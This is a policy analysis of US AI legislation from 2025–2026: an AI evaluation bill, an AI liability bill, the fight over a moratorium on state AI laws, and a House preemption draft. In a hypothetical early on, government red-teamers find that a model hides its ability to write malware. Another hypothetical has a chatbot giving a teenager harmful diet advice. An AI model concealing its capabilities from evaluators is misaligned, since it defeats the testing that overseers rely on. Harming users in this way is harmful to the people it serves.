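Suppose the next Congress passes the bill unchanged and the president signs it on March 1, 2027. That day, a company starts training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Taking steps to start a training run makes it a covered developer, so it must immediately join a program that the department has until May 30 to create. The ban on deployment also has no grace period, so read literally, it would stop companies from selling access to covered models until the program opened. A court probably wouldn't fine anyone for failing to join a program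 that didn't exist, but the sponsors could avoid the problem by adding a start date.

In June the department asks for the company's code and training data. It must already know about the training run, because the bill doesn't require the company to announce one. Training ends in September, and the company supplies the weights. The department's specialists then try to get around the model's safeguards, using methods at least as strong as those they expect real attackers to use. They find that the model hides its ability to write malware. The company receives a report on the risks, and the program recommends ways to contain them.

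The company could release the model the next day. The bill sets no passing grade and doesn't let the secretary refuse a release because of a bad result. But if the company withheld the weights and released the model anyway, it would owe at least $1 million a day. A model that earns $2 billion a year brings in about $5.5 million a day, so the company could pay the minimum and keep most of its revenue. That would be risky, though, because the bill sets no maximum fine.

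The company could also keep the model for its own research, because the ban applies only when a developer provides access to a model outside its own custody.

The secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight by February 24, 2028, and update it every year. If the program had opened on its deadline, the first plan would be based on about nine months of testing. The plan would have to recommend standards, licensing requirements and ways to monitor AI hardware. The program would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization." It would end on March 1, 2034, unless Congress renewed it.

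### Why safety groups liked it

In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance site published *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), one author's assessment of the bill. The author called the bill "a great first step" and was pleased that the sponsors took superintelligence seriously enough to mention nationalization. The author wrote that the bill would not by itself prevent anyone from building superintelligence too early, but would give the government people who could assess AI and a precedent for imposing costs on developers.

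The author wanted the permanent plan to cover how the United States could be confident that other countries were not building superintelligence. The author also objected that the bill required no disclosure before training or internal use. That objection is mostly right. The department could demand materials from a company that had started training and fine it for refusing, but the bill gave the department no way to learn about the training run.

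Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the bill the day it was introduced, though its statement doesn't use the word "endorse." According to MacKenzie, the group's president, Brad Carson, argued that if Silicon Valley is right that AI could surpass human intelligence, Congress needs to get serious about oversight. A senator who doubts the companies' predictions can accept that argument, because it only requires Congress to act as if they might be true.

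### Is it a veto?

The bill's text contains no approval step and no safety criteria that a model must meet. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* nevertheless describes the bill as requiring "testing and approval" before deployment, and quotes Dean Ball, the former White House policy writer, calling it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI." Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reports that a model would have to meet safety criteria.

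Ball still has a point, because the bill doesn't define what it means to "participate" and sets no deadline for finishing a test. Officials who disliked a model, or the company that made it, could keep asking for more material. A company that thought a request unnecessary would risk $1 million a day while it challenged it in court. The Romney bill of 2024 gave officials more formal power, since they could prohibit a release, but it gave them 90 days to complete a review. A rule that treats a developer as compliant if the department hasn't finished within, say, 90 days would answer most of this objection.

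Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill provides no new money, which would make delays more likely. Developers might have to wait for a few testers borrowed from other work. The *Review* also predicts that the program would be "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort." MIRI's author hoped for much the same outcome, so the two disagree mainly about whether regulation is desirable.

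Reason argues that both Hawley bills would divert time and resources from keeping the American lead in AI. Supporters can reply that the evaluation bill also covers foreign companies that offer large models in the United States. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the leading Chinese models, used only about a tenth of the threshold by the estimate given earlier, so most of the burden would fall on American companies. How much it slowed them would depend on the department.

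Reason also considers the threat to jobs overblown. Testing a model is an odd way to assess that threat, because a laboratory can find out whether a model does a bookkeeper's work well, but not how many employers will fire their bookkeepers. Jobs clearly matter to the sponsors, though. In their statements to Axios for *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, both mentioned labor and civil liberties but not superintelligence. Safety groups got a bill that covers superintelligence partly because it also covers things that worry more voters.

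These critics did not raise the danger of theft. The department could end up holding the weights of every leading American model, and the bill has no rules for protecting them. The department's nuclear weapons laboratories have long experience keeping secrets, but the collection would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

### How the AI LEAD Act would work

Durbin's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) has no compute threshold. It applies to nearly any software that helps make predictions, recommendations or decisions, from a frontier model to a spam filter. A claimant could win against a developer by proving any one of these:

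- The developer designed the product carelessly.
- It gave inadequate instructions or warnings.
- The product did not live up to a specific promise.
- The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even when people misused it in a foreseeable way.

The last is strict liability. A claimant alleging careless design must normally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The bill does not apply that test to strict liability or provide another, so judges would have to decide what makes a model "defective" when nobody was careless. Every large model makes mistakes, so a lot of money could depend on their decision.

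The U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue under the bill. Companies are not on the list, possibly by mistake, since the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer." In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court read "individual" in another law to mean a human being, so Hugging Face probably could not have sued OpenAI under this bill.

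Developers could not use contracts or terms of service to waive these rights or force customers into arbitration. People would have four years to sue after they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. States could pass stronger protections.

The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's summary, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, says this raises concerns about due process and fairness. The Supreme Court has allowed some retroactive liability. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), it let Congress make mine operators compensate former workers with black lung disease. But in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), it rejected a law that made a company pay for retired miners decades after the company had left the coal business.

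### A hospital stay and an epidemic

Suppose a chatbot gives a 15-year-old girl increasingly extreme diet advice until she spends a month in the hospital, and her parents face $80,000 in bills. They could argue that the developer should have made the chatbot stop and refer her to a doctor, and point to a competitor's chatbot that does. The bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to someone under 18, which weakens one of the developer's main defenses against a failure-to-warn claim. The family could also recover legal fees, so a lawyer might take a case of this size.

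Suppose a man uses a frontier model to help him make and release a pathogen that kills 10,000 people. At $2 million in lost income for each victim, the damages would come to $20 billion. The families would have to show that the model's help was a legally sufficient cause of the deaths, and the developer would argue that the man could have learned the same things from published papers. If the families won and the developer had $5 billion, they would collect a quarter of the damages.

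The bill has a partial remedy for this. If the developer is insolvent, a court may hold a deployer liable for the full amount. A large cloud company that ran the model for customers might therefore have to pay the other $15 billion. That gives cloud companies a reason to examine the models they host closely. But if the man had downloaded the weights and run the model himself, he would be the deployer, and he would have no money. If he had also removed the model's safeguards, the developer could argue that it was not strictly liable because his change was the sole cause of the deaths.

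### Comparing the two texts

| | Evaluation bill | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Systems above 10^26 operations | Almost any AI software |
| When the main duty applies | Before outside access | After someone suffers harm |
| Who starts the process | Energy Department | Injured people and attorneys general |
| What a dangerous model leads to | A report and recommendations | Damages, and possibly a court order |
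| Financial penalty | At least $1 million a day | Damages, plus federal civil penalties of unstated size |
| End date | Seven years after enactment | None |

Only the liability bill could clearly force a company that had shared everything with the government to withdraw a dangerous model, and a judge could order this only after someone had been harmed. That is acceptable in the case of the girl in the hospital, because harm to one user can lead the company to protect millions of others. It's much worse in the case of the pathogen, because thousands of people would already be dead. Testing under the evaluation bill could find that danger in time, but the company would still decide whether to withdraw the model.

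The bills would work better together. Under the AI LEAD Act, a court must treat a product as defective if it violates a safety law meant to reduce the relevant risk. If a court agreed that the evaluation bill was such a law, a company that skipped the federal evaluation could lose much of its defense in a later lawsuit. A company that took the test, got a bad result and released the model anyway would have trouble claiming that it could not have foreseen the harm. The families would still have to obtain the result, which could be difficult because the evaluation bill calls for classified testing. The sponsors could solve that by requiring an unclassified summary.

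### Who wrote the bills, and what happened to them

Endorsements are easier to document than authorship. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* lists 12 endorsers of the AI LEAD Act, including Encode, a trial lawyers' association and several groups for parents, but names no outside drafter. Adam Billen of Encode said the bill would avoid repeating the mistake of shielding social media companies from liability. Neither ARI nor MIRI's author claimed a part in writing the evaluation bill. Its terms "scheming" and "loss-of-control" come from safety researchers, but the sponsors could have picked them up at their own hearings. Advocates also sometimes help without taking credit, as the Center for AI Policy offered to do, so their silence is only weak evidence that they weren't involved.

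The Senate sent the evaluation bill to Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee, which had taken no action on it by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. In September, after the Hugging Face breach, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to request a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX."

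The AI LEAD Act went to the Judiciary Committee. As of June 2026, BillTrack50 showed no further action, even though Durbin is the committee's senior Democrat. Sens. Peter Welch (D-Vt.), Angus King (I-Maine) and Marsha Blackburn (R-Tenn.) did become cosponsors in March 2026, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Blackburn had just released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. Its liability rules were very similar to the AI LEAD Act's and included the same exception for a "manifestly unreasonable" design, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

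In October 2026, Hawley and Sen. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a narrower liability bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the federal anti-hacking law to AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face criminal and civil liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and they failed to take reasonable precautions. The anti-hacking law already lets companies sue, so the new bill could help a victim like Hugging Face, while the AI LEAD Act probably would not.

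Hawley's reasons differ from those of many safety groups. At his September hearing, he said he did not know whether AI threatens humanity's existence, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He objected to companies describing their products as out of control without accepting responsibility for the damage. He also opposed letting those companies help write the regulations or giving them an antitrust exemption. Advocates who want developers to cooperate on safety could therefore find that he supports them on liability but opposes the antitrust bill.

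## Lobbying after the 2024 election: opposing a ban on state AI laws

President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, so developers no longer had to report their largest training runs to the federal government. Congress had passed no law to replace that requirement. Safety groups now had their best chance of winning binding rules in the states, where California and New York were considering bills on frontier models. In May 2025, House Republicans moved to stop states from enforcing AI laws, and the groups had to spend much of the year defending state laws, many of which had not yet been passed.

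### The House text and the broadband money

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released the text of its proposed moratorium on May 11. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems," according to Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025). The moratorium covered existing and future laws and offered no federal safety rules in exchange.

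Republicans put the moratorium on state AI laws in their main budget bill because the Senate can pass such a bill by a simple majority, through a procedure called reconciliation. The House exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties and approved the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had (Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*). Her no vote would have defeated the bill, though House leaders could then have dropped the moratorium to regain her support.

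The Senate's Byrd Rule limits reconciliation bills to provisions about the budget, and a ban on state AI laws might not have qualified on its own. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote it so that states that enforced AI laws would lose federal broadband grants. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, accepted this version around June 21 (Mintz 2025).

The change solved a procedural problem but created a political one. *Senate strips AI moratorium* (Axios, 2025) reported that some Republican senators already thought their own states had good AI laws, and that popular internet grants were now at risk too. In late June Cruz released another version, which would cut states off only from a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, and no longer from the $42 billion broadband program (Insurance Journal, 2025). If the money were divided equally, each state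 would get $10 million from the new fund, compared with $840 million from the broadband program.

Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the $42 billion was still at risk. If Cruz was right, a large state could have turned down the money and kept its AI laws, so the moratorium would not have given the industry the single national rule it wanted.

### A compromise that lasted a day

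Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the moratorium because of laws such as her state's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz announced a compromise. The ban would last five years and would spare state laws on child safety and on artists' voices and likenesses, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. She agreed partly because she thought Cruz would then help her Kids Online Safety Act, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

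At 9:55 that night, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, published an analysis of the new text. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) argued that the exemption would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, and a court could easily call that disproportionate. The drafters might have meant the burden condition to apply only to common law, the last item in the list of exemptions, but the comma before the condition suggested that it applied to the whole list. Companies could probably also have sued over individual laws to find out whether they were exempt.

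Supporters of the compromise disagreed. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the text simply named a few kinds of generally applicable law that would be exempt. Even if judges had eventually accepted that reading, Tennessee might have spent years in court.

On Monday, advocacy groups sent LawAI's analysis to Senate leaders, while Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. That night she said her own compromise was "unacceptable" because it did less than her children's bill to let states protect minors, according to News From The States. She joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The amendment passed 99 to 1 early on Tuesday, July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no. The moratorium had been the top priority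 of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

The vote count exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once he saw that he would lose. Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them could have removed it if every Democrat voted with them. News From The States had expected Josh Hawley, Jerry Moran and Ron Johnson to oppose the moratorium, and Woolf also lists Rand Paul among the rebels. The moratorium may therefore have been in trouble before Blackburn changed her mind, though the compromise might have won some of these senators back.

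### Safety groups and their allies

Encode says it "built and still run[s]" the coalition against federal attempts to block state AI laws. It did help lead two large letters to the Senate. Encode (2025) announced the first, from more than 140 groups, on June 28 alongside Common Sense Media and two other children's or youth organizations. ARI also helped lead the second, which a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) sent two days later, after the compromise appeared.

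Very few of the signers work mainly on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute signed the second letter, but so did the school superintendents' association, the NAACP, the Music Artists Coalition and several groups that fight pornography or human trafficking. The letter was about children, artists and consumers, and didn't mention weapons or loss of control over AI. It also made two arguments that are in tension: states might lose broadband money they were counting on, and the new fund was so small that many states would ignore the ban.

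ARI helped coordinate a petition that had more than 60,000 names by mid-June. It also offered reporters interviews with parents campaigning against the moratorium (MacKenzie, *Coalition of Kids Safety, Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Block Moratorium*). To show senators that voters agreed, the campaign cited a poll in which more than four in five voters said America "shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade" (Common Sense Media, *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce*, 2025). That wording was bound to attract agreement, and even someone who favored a two-year pause could have said yes. The poll is decent evidence that a ten-year ban was unpopular, but it provides little evidence of whether voters wanted states to regulate frontier models.

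State officials probably had more influence on Republican senators than any petition. Encode publicized a letter from 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states, led by a Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 attorneys general also objected, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee release about Cantwell's campaign. Texas state Sen. Angela Paxton, a Republican who had just helped pass a law protecting children from AI, pointed out that her legislature would not meet again for two years and so could not quickly repair the damage.

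Another ally, the progressive group Demand Progress, organized more than 140 unions, tech worker groups and others against the broadband condition, according to its *Senate AI Moratorium Worse than House Version*. On June 18, Cantwell and Blackburn held an online discussion with the attorneys general of their two states. Blackburn therefore heard from a Republican official in her own state well before LawAI published its analysis.

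LawAI's contribution is still the easiest to trace. LawAI identified a flaw in the clause that had won Blackburn over, and she gave up the deal a day later. But Bannon's calls came the same day, and nobody outside her office can tell which mattered more. The safety groups seem to have contributed legal analysis and coordination, while their allies brought voters and credibility with Republicans.

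Transformer credits Encode, ARI and LawAI but calls the result a victory for opponents of the tech industry more than for AI safety. It guesses that a moratorium limited to laws like SB 1047, California's vetoed bill on extreme risks, would have passed. Senator Blackburn's later work supports that guess. She abandoned the moratorium over concerns about singers and children, but an early outline of her own AI bill, described by National Law Review, would have preempted the state laws safety groups cared about most, those on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

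### The defense bill and the December order

In November 2025, Trump urged Congress to put a federal AI standard in the defense bill (the NDAA) or pass it separately. His AI adviser, David Sacks, led a late push to add preemption of state AI laws to the bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress again drops bid to block state AI laws*. Much of the summer's coalition opposed the effort again. Demand Progress' *250 Orgs to Congress Don't Ban State AI Laws* describes a letter signed by more than 250 organizations. House members also wrote a letter in opposition, citing a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of adults, including 79 percent of Republicans, wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security (Office of Rep. Matsui's *Letter opposing AI moratorium and proposed AI preemption executive order* (2025)).

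House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded on December 2 that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Kraus's *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026) notes that the final law has a title on AI and other emerging technologies, so negotiators had no general objection to AI provisions. They settled the preemption question in private, so this time there was no roll call to show how many Republicans opposed it.

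Nine days later, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits, grant conditions and federal agencies. The table combines the order's text with the progress reported in Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

| Step | Due | Status on April 24, 2026 |
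|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | Companies and states still waiting to see its targets |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Not published |
| Limits on broadband money for states on that list | March 11, 2026 | Not published |
| Federal Trade Commission statement on state laws that alter models' "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 | Not issued |
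| Federal Communications Commission proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Clock not started |
| Proposal to Congress for a national law | No date | Released March 20, 2026 |

The order names only one state law, Colorado's, which deals with discrimination by algorithms. A leaked draft had also criticized California's new frontier AI law, according to DLA Piper (2025). California's law is still at risk because Trump told the Commerce Department to look for laws that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, and the California law consists largely of disclosure duties.

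The order also said that the proposal to Congress should not preempt state laws on child safety, data centers or the government's own use of AI, but it made no exception for frontier safety laws. If Congress followed this plan, many groups that had signed the summer's letters would get what they wanted, while Encode and ARI would lose the state laws they had worked for.

### Two Republican plans for a federal law

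The proposal Trump had ordered was a four-page list of priorities. It would bar states from regulating AI development or penalizing developers when someone else used their models to break the law. States could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). If someone used a model to make a pathogen, a state might therefore be unable to punish the company that built the model.

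Safety groups would have gotten little in return. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to make sure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and plan for the risks. It mentioned consulting developers but didn't ask Congress to make them submit to tests, and it opposed creating any new federal body to write AI rules.

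Two days earlier, Blackburn had released a 291-page discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It went much further, combining the AI LEAD Act's liability rules with a testing program like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). It would also have given CAISI a basis in law.

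Its preemption was narrower than the White House wanted. States could have kept generally applicable laws and passed stronger protections for children. Barnes & Thornburg warned clients not to assume they could end their state-law compliance programs.

But Blackburn also wanted to end Section 230, require audits for political bias, and declare that training AI on copyrighted works without permission is not fair use. Each of these would have brought new opponents, and the last contradicted the White House, which wanted to leave the question to the courts. She was running for governor of Tennessee at the time (Roll Call, *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*, 2026), so the draft may have been partly a campaign document. Its main value to safety groups was that a prominent Trump ally had endorsed federal testing for loss of control.

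### How the strategy changed

Advocates who wanted Republican support relied more on national security arguments. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network made that case to the House China committee in June 2025. Encode says it secured language in a Senate defense spending report directing DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to prioritize research on AI reliability and on interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Some groups on the right went further, comparing the most capable models to aircraft and nuclear technology and asking Trump to order mandatory tests before their release, according to Developments Today's *A new political bloc enters the AI regulation fight*.

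Other appeals to the right were religious. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Woolf that many evangelicals object to AI because they believe God gave humans a special place that no machine should take. That belief is a stronger argument for banning superintelligence than for requiring audits.

Private auditors became more prominent too. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 model bill had already shifted much of the review work from government reviewers to auditors. In Michigan, Sarah Lightner, a Republican state representative, proposed annual outside audits of large developers, and Illinois later enacted an audit requirement with Encode's support. Anton Leicht, a policy writer quoted in Transformer, worried that private governance would make lawmakers complacent and leave them knowing less about the technology when they needed to act.

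Advocates began defending state AI laws in Washington while still working to pass them in the states. Encode formally sponsored SB 53, the transparency law that California enacted in September 2025, and supported New York's RAISE Act. Encode says that it, ARI and their allies also collected more than 3,800 signatures from Massachusetts voters asking Representative Lori Trahan not to cosponsor a bill banning state AI laws.

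Both sides also began raising money for elections. In August 2025 a group of companies and executives including Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. Brad Carson of ARI and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, started a rival network called Public First that November. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026. Election money let safety advocates promise to help members of Congress whom the industry attacked, but Anthropic's gift also made the advocates look less independent of the companies they wanted to regulate.

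By April 2026, another pro-industry group planned to spend $100 million, and Alliance for a Better Future, a new child-safety group, planned to spend at least $10 million (Mitchell 2026, *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations*). Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy arm of the industry super PAC Leading the Future, told Mitchell that protecting children was "smart politics" because it could persuade child-safety groups to accept preemption.

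### Prudence or retreat?

The best argument that this strategy was prudent is that California, New York and Illinois enacted frontier AI laws after the Senate vote, and the moratorium would have kept them from enforcing those laws until 2035. The White House opposed any new AI regulator, so a group that demanded a federal licensing agency in 2025 had almost no chance of getting one.

Blocking preemption also improved the groups' bargaining position. Companies that want one national rule have to get it from Congress, and they want it more as states pass more laws. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* predicted in December 2025 that the industry would have to offer much more next time. The House draft of June 2026, which paired preemption with audits, fits that prediction. But Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank skeptical of tech regulation,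 told a panel that waiting makes preemption harder because state laws differ (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026)). Those differences could also make a bargain harder to write.

Critics can point out that the main state bills of 2025 left out provisions of SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for critical harms, required them to be able to shut their models down, and made cloud companies monitor large customers. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) found that the 2025 bills dropped the liability provisions and concentrated on transparency. The campaign in Washington may not have built support for stronger laws either, because senators heard mainly about children and musicians, and a senator who voted against the moratorium for those reasons has made no commitment to stop a dangerous model.

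The election explains only part of this change. Phillips-Robins and Singer attribute the turn to transparency partly to the fight over SB 1047, which ended before Trump won. Some groups also did not lower their demands. The Center for AI Policy still wanted deployment permits in April 2025, and ControlAI moved from campaigning against deepfakes to seeking a ban on superintelligence. On balance, defending state laws seems prudent, because losing them would have left advocates with no binding rules and little to bargain with. The weaker content of those laws is a real drawback, but the groups accepted much of it in California and New York, not in the fight against the moratorium.

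### Blocking a bill and passing one

Blocking the moratorium took far fewer votes than passing a safety law would have. Senate Democrats needed four Republicans to remove the provision. To pass a frontier AI bill, they would have needed 13 to end debate, then a House majority and Trump's signature. A group can also block a provision by finding one fatal ambiguity in one clause, as LawAI did, while the sponsor of a new law has to resolve every ambiguity in it.

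The coalition was broad because its members only had to agree to oppose the moratorium. A music group, Bannon and the Future of Life Institute could do that without agreeing on who should test a model or when the government should stop its release. A bill that set rules on testing and release would probably lose the support of some members.

MacKenzie, of ARI, was more hopeful. He told Woolf in 2025 that the issue had brought members of both parties together, and he expected them to pass more safeguards after the TAKE IT DOWN Act. But although 99 senators had voted to let states keep regulating AI, the two bills introduced that September by Hawley, one of the moratorium's fiercest opponents, were still in committee in June 2026.

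## Trading state laws for federal rules: the House bills of 2026

The Great American AI Act, which Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026, would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would also require the largest developers to follow federal safety rules. Obernolte had supported the moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on another preemption bill. Trahan agreed despite Encode's petition in her state against such a bill. According to Charlie Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), she cited the hacking ability of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April.

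Safety groups had to decide whether the federal rules were worth giving up the state laws. That depended on how the two sets of rules compared, when each change would take effect, who would enforce the new rules, and what the states would have passed during those three years.

### What the June draft offered

The draft copied much of its structure from the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Those developers would have to publish and follow a safety plan, and hire a licensed private auditor to check their compliance and whether the plan was good enough.

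The draft's definition of catastrophic risk also followed the state laws, but left out one condition. The states count deaths, injuries or damage only if they come from a single incident, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Without that condition, a model that helped with many small attacks might have qualified as a catastrophic risk.

The draft would move CAISI out of NIST and have it license the auditors. *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, puts CAISI's current funding at $15 million. The draft would provide $100 million a year, nearly seven times as much.

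The draft would let employees who suffered retaliation for reporting a violation of federal AI law get their jobs back with double back pay. It protects a much narrower set of reports than Grassley's whistleblower bill, which also covers people who report a substantial and specific danger. Bullock thought the draft's version added little, because state whistleblower laws already protect people who report lawbreaking.

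| Clause | June draft | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | Every six months, by licensed auditors | No | No | Yes, without licensing |
| Whistleblower clause | Reports of violations of federal AI law | Also notice of rights and an anonymous channel | None in the Forum's comparison | Also notice of rights and an anonymous channel |
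| Ownership filings | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation, counted daily | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Developers with under $50 million in revenue | Exempt | Some duties | Some duties | Some duties |

On paper, the draft's audit provisions were better than those in the state laws, but its provisions on incident reports, whistleblowers and ownership filings were worse than some states'. The last row of the table would matter for a laboratory that relies on investors' money. Such a company could train a model above the threshold without having any federal obligations, and preemption would free it from the state rules as well.

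Bullock argued that comparing the texts understates the federal advantage, because the Commerce Department could write detailed regulations. California's law lets a company comply with a very thin safety plan, and he gave xAI's as an example. Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors with little oversight. Under the draft, Commerce could set a minimum quality for the plans, and CAISI could revoke the license of an auditor that wasn't independent. Those powers would matter much less if the commerce secretary didn't use them, and Bullock noted that Howard Lutnick, who held the job, had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

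### What a $1 million fine is worth

Summaries of the draft describe its fine in two ways. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* gives a maximum of $1 million a day, which could be read as one limit for all of a company's violations. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the fine as $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. The FRONTIER Act, the bill that took over the frontier safety rules in July, clearly uses the second formula. It also sets a much larger fine for defying an emergency order and a much smaller one for failing to register.

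The table shows the most a company could owe under that bill after 30 days, assuming it is covered by the rule it breaks.

| What the company does for 30 days | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million annual revenue | Share of $40 billion annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to register | $300,000 | 0.06% | Under 0.001% |
| Breaks one safety rule | $30 million | 6% | 0.075% |
| Breaks three safety rules | $90 million | 18% | 0.225% |
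| Violates an emergency order | $300 million | 60% | 0.75% |

A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $30 million in about six and a half hours. The fine would have to be $80 million a day to reach 6 percent of annual revenue over the same month. The court orders that the federal and state attorneys general could seek would probably matter more to a company this large than the fine.

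The Forum thought the federal fines might be weaker than the states' because state prosecutors might be able to count several violations in one day. But California's limit might apply only once to a single violation that lasted a month, in which case the federal fine would be larger from the second day.

### How much state law would disappear

The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Trahan's office said this would "federalize" the three frontier laws, meaning it would replace them with federal versions that state attorneys general could help enforce. The only other laws the office named as preempted were California's law on training-data summaries and part of the state's law on watermarks for AI-generated images, video and audio.

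Bullock expected judges to find many more. No federal preemption law has used the phrase "specifically regulating," so courts would have to look to similar laws. He thought they would consider a state law's practical effect as well as its stated subject. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk, because in practice the ban controlled how slaughterhouses operated, and a federal law already regulated them.

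By the same reasoning, the draft might override a state law on selling chatbots to children if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock thought this possible for laws such as Idaho's chatbot act, and he was nearly certain the draft would override parts of a Texas law that forbids developing AI to produce sexual images of children. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that many state laws don't separate development from deployment.

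The draft put some child-safety laws at risk and offered no federal child-safety rules to replace them. This was a political problem because groups advocating for children and artists had made up much of the coalition of more than 130 organizations against the 2025 moratorium. Bullock thought most AI safety advocates would support the bill or stay neutral if it clearly replaced only the three frontier laws, and that other opponents, including child-safety advocates, would probably do the same.

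### Whether to accept preemption

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework introduced so far for frontier AI, but he thought it would do more harm than good if Congress passed it unchanged.

He argued mainly that the government would eventually have to deal with dangerous models and would do it badly without a federal law. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone. Whether or not the danger was real, the department was using powers designed for other purposes, and the company had no regular way to contest the decision. A federal office would also need years to hire specialists and learn the work, so it helps to start early even if the first rules are weak.

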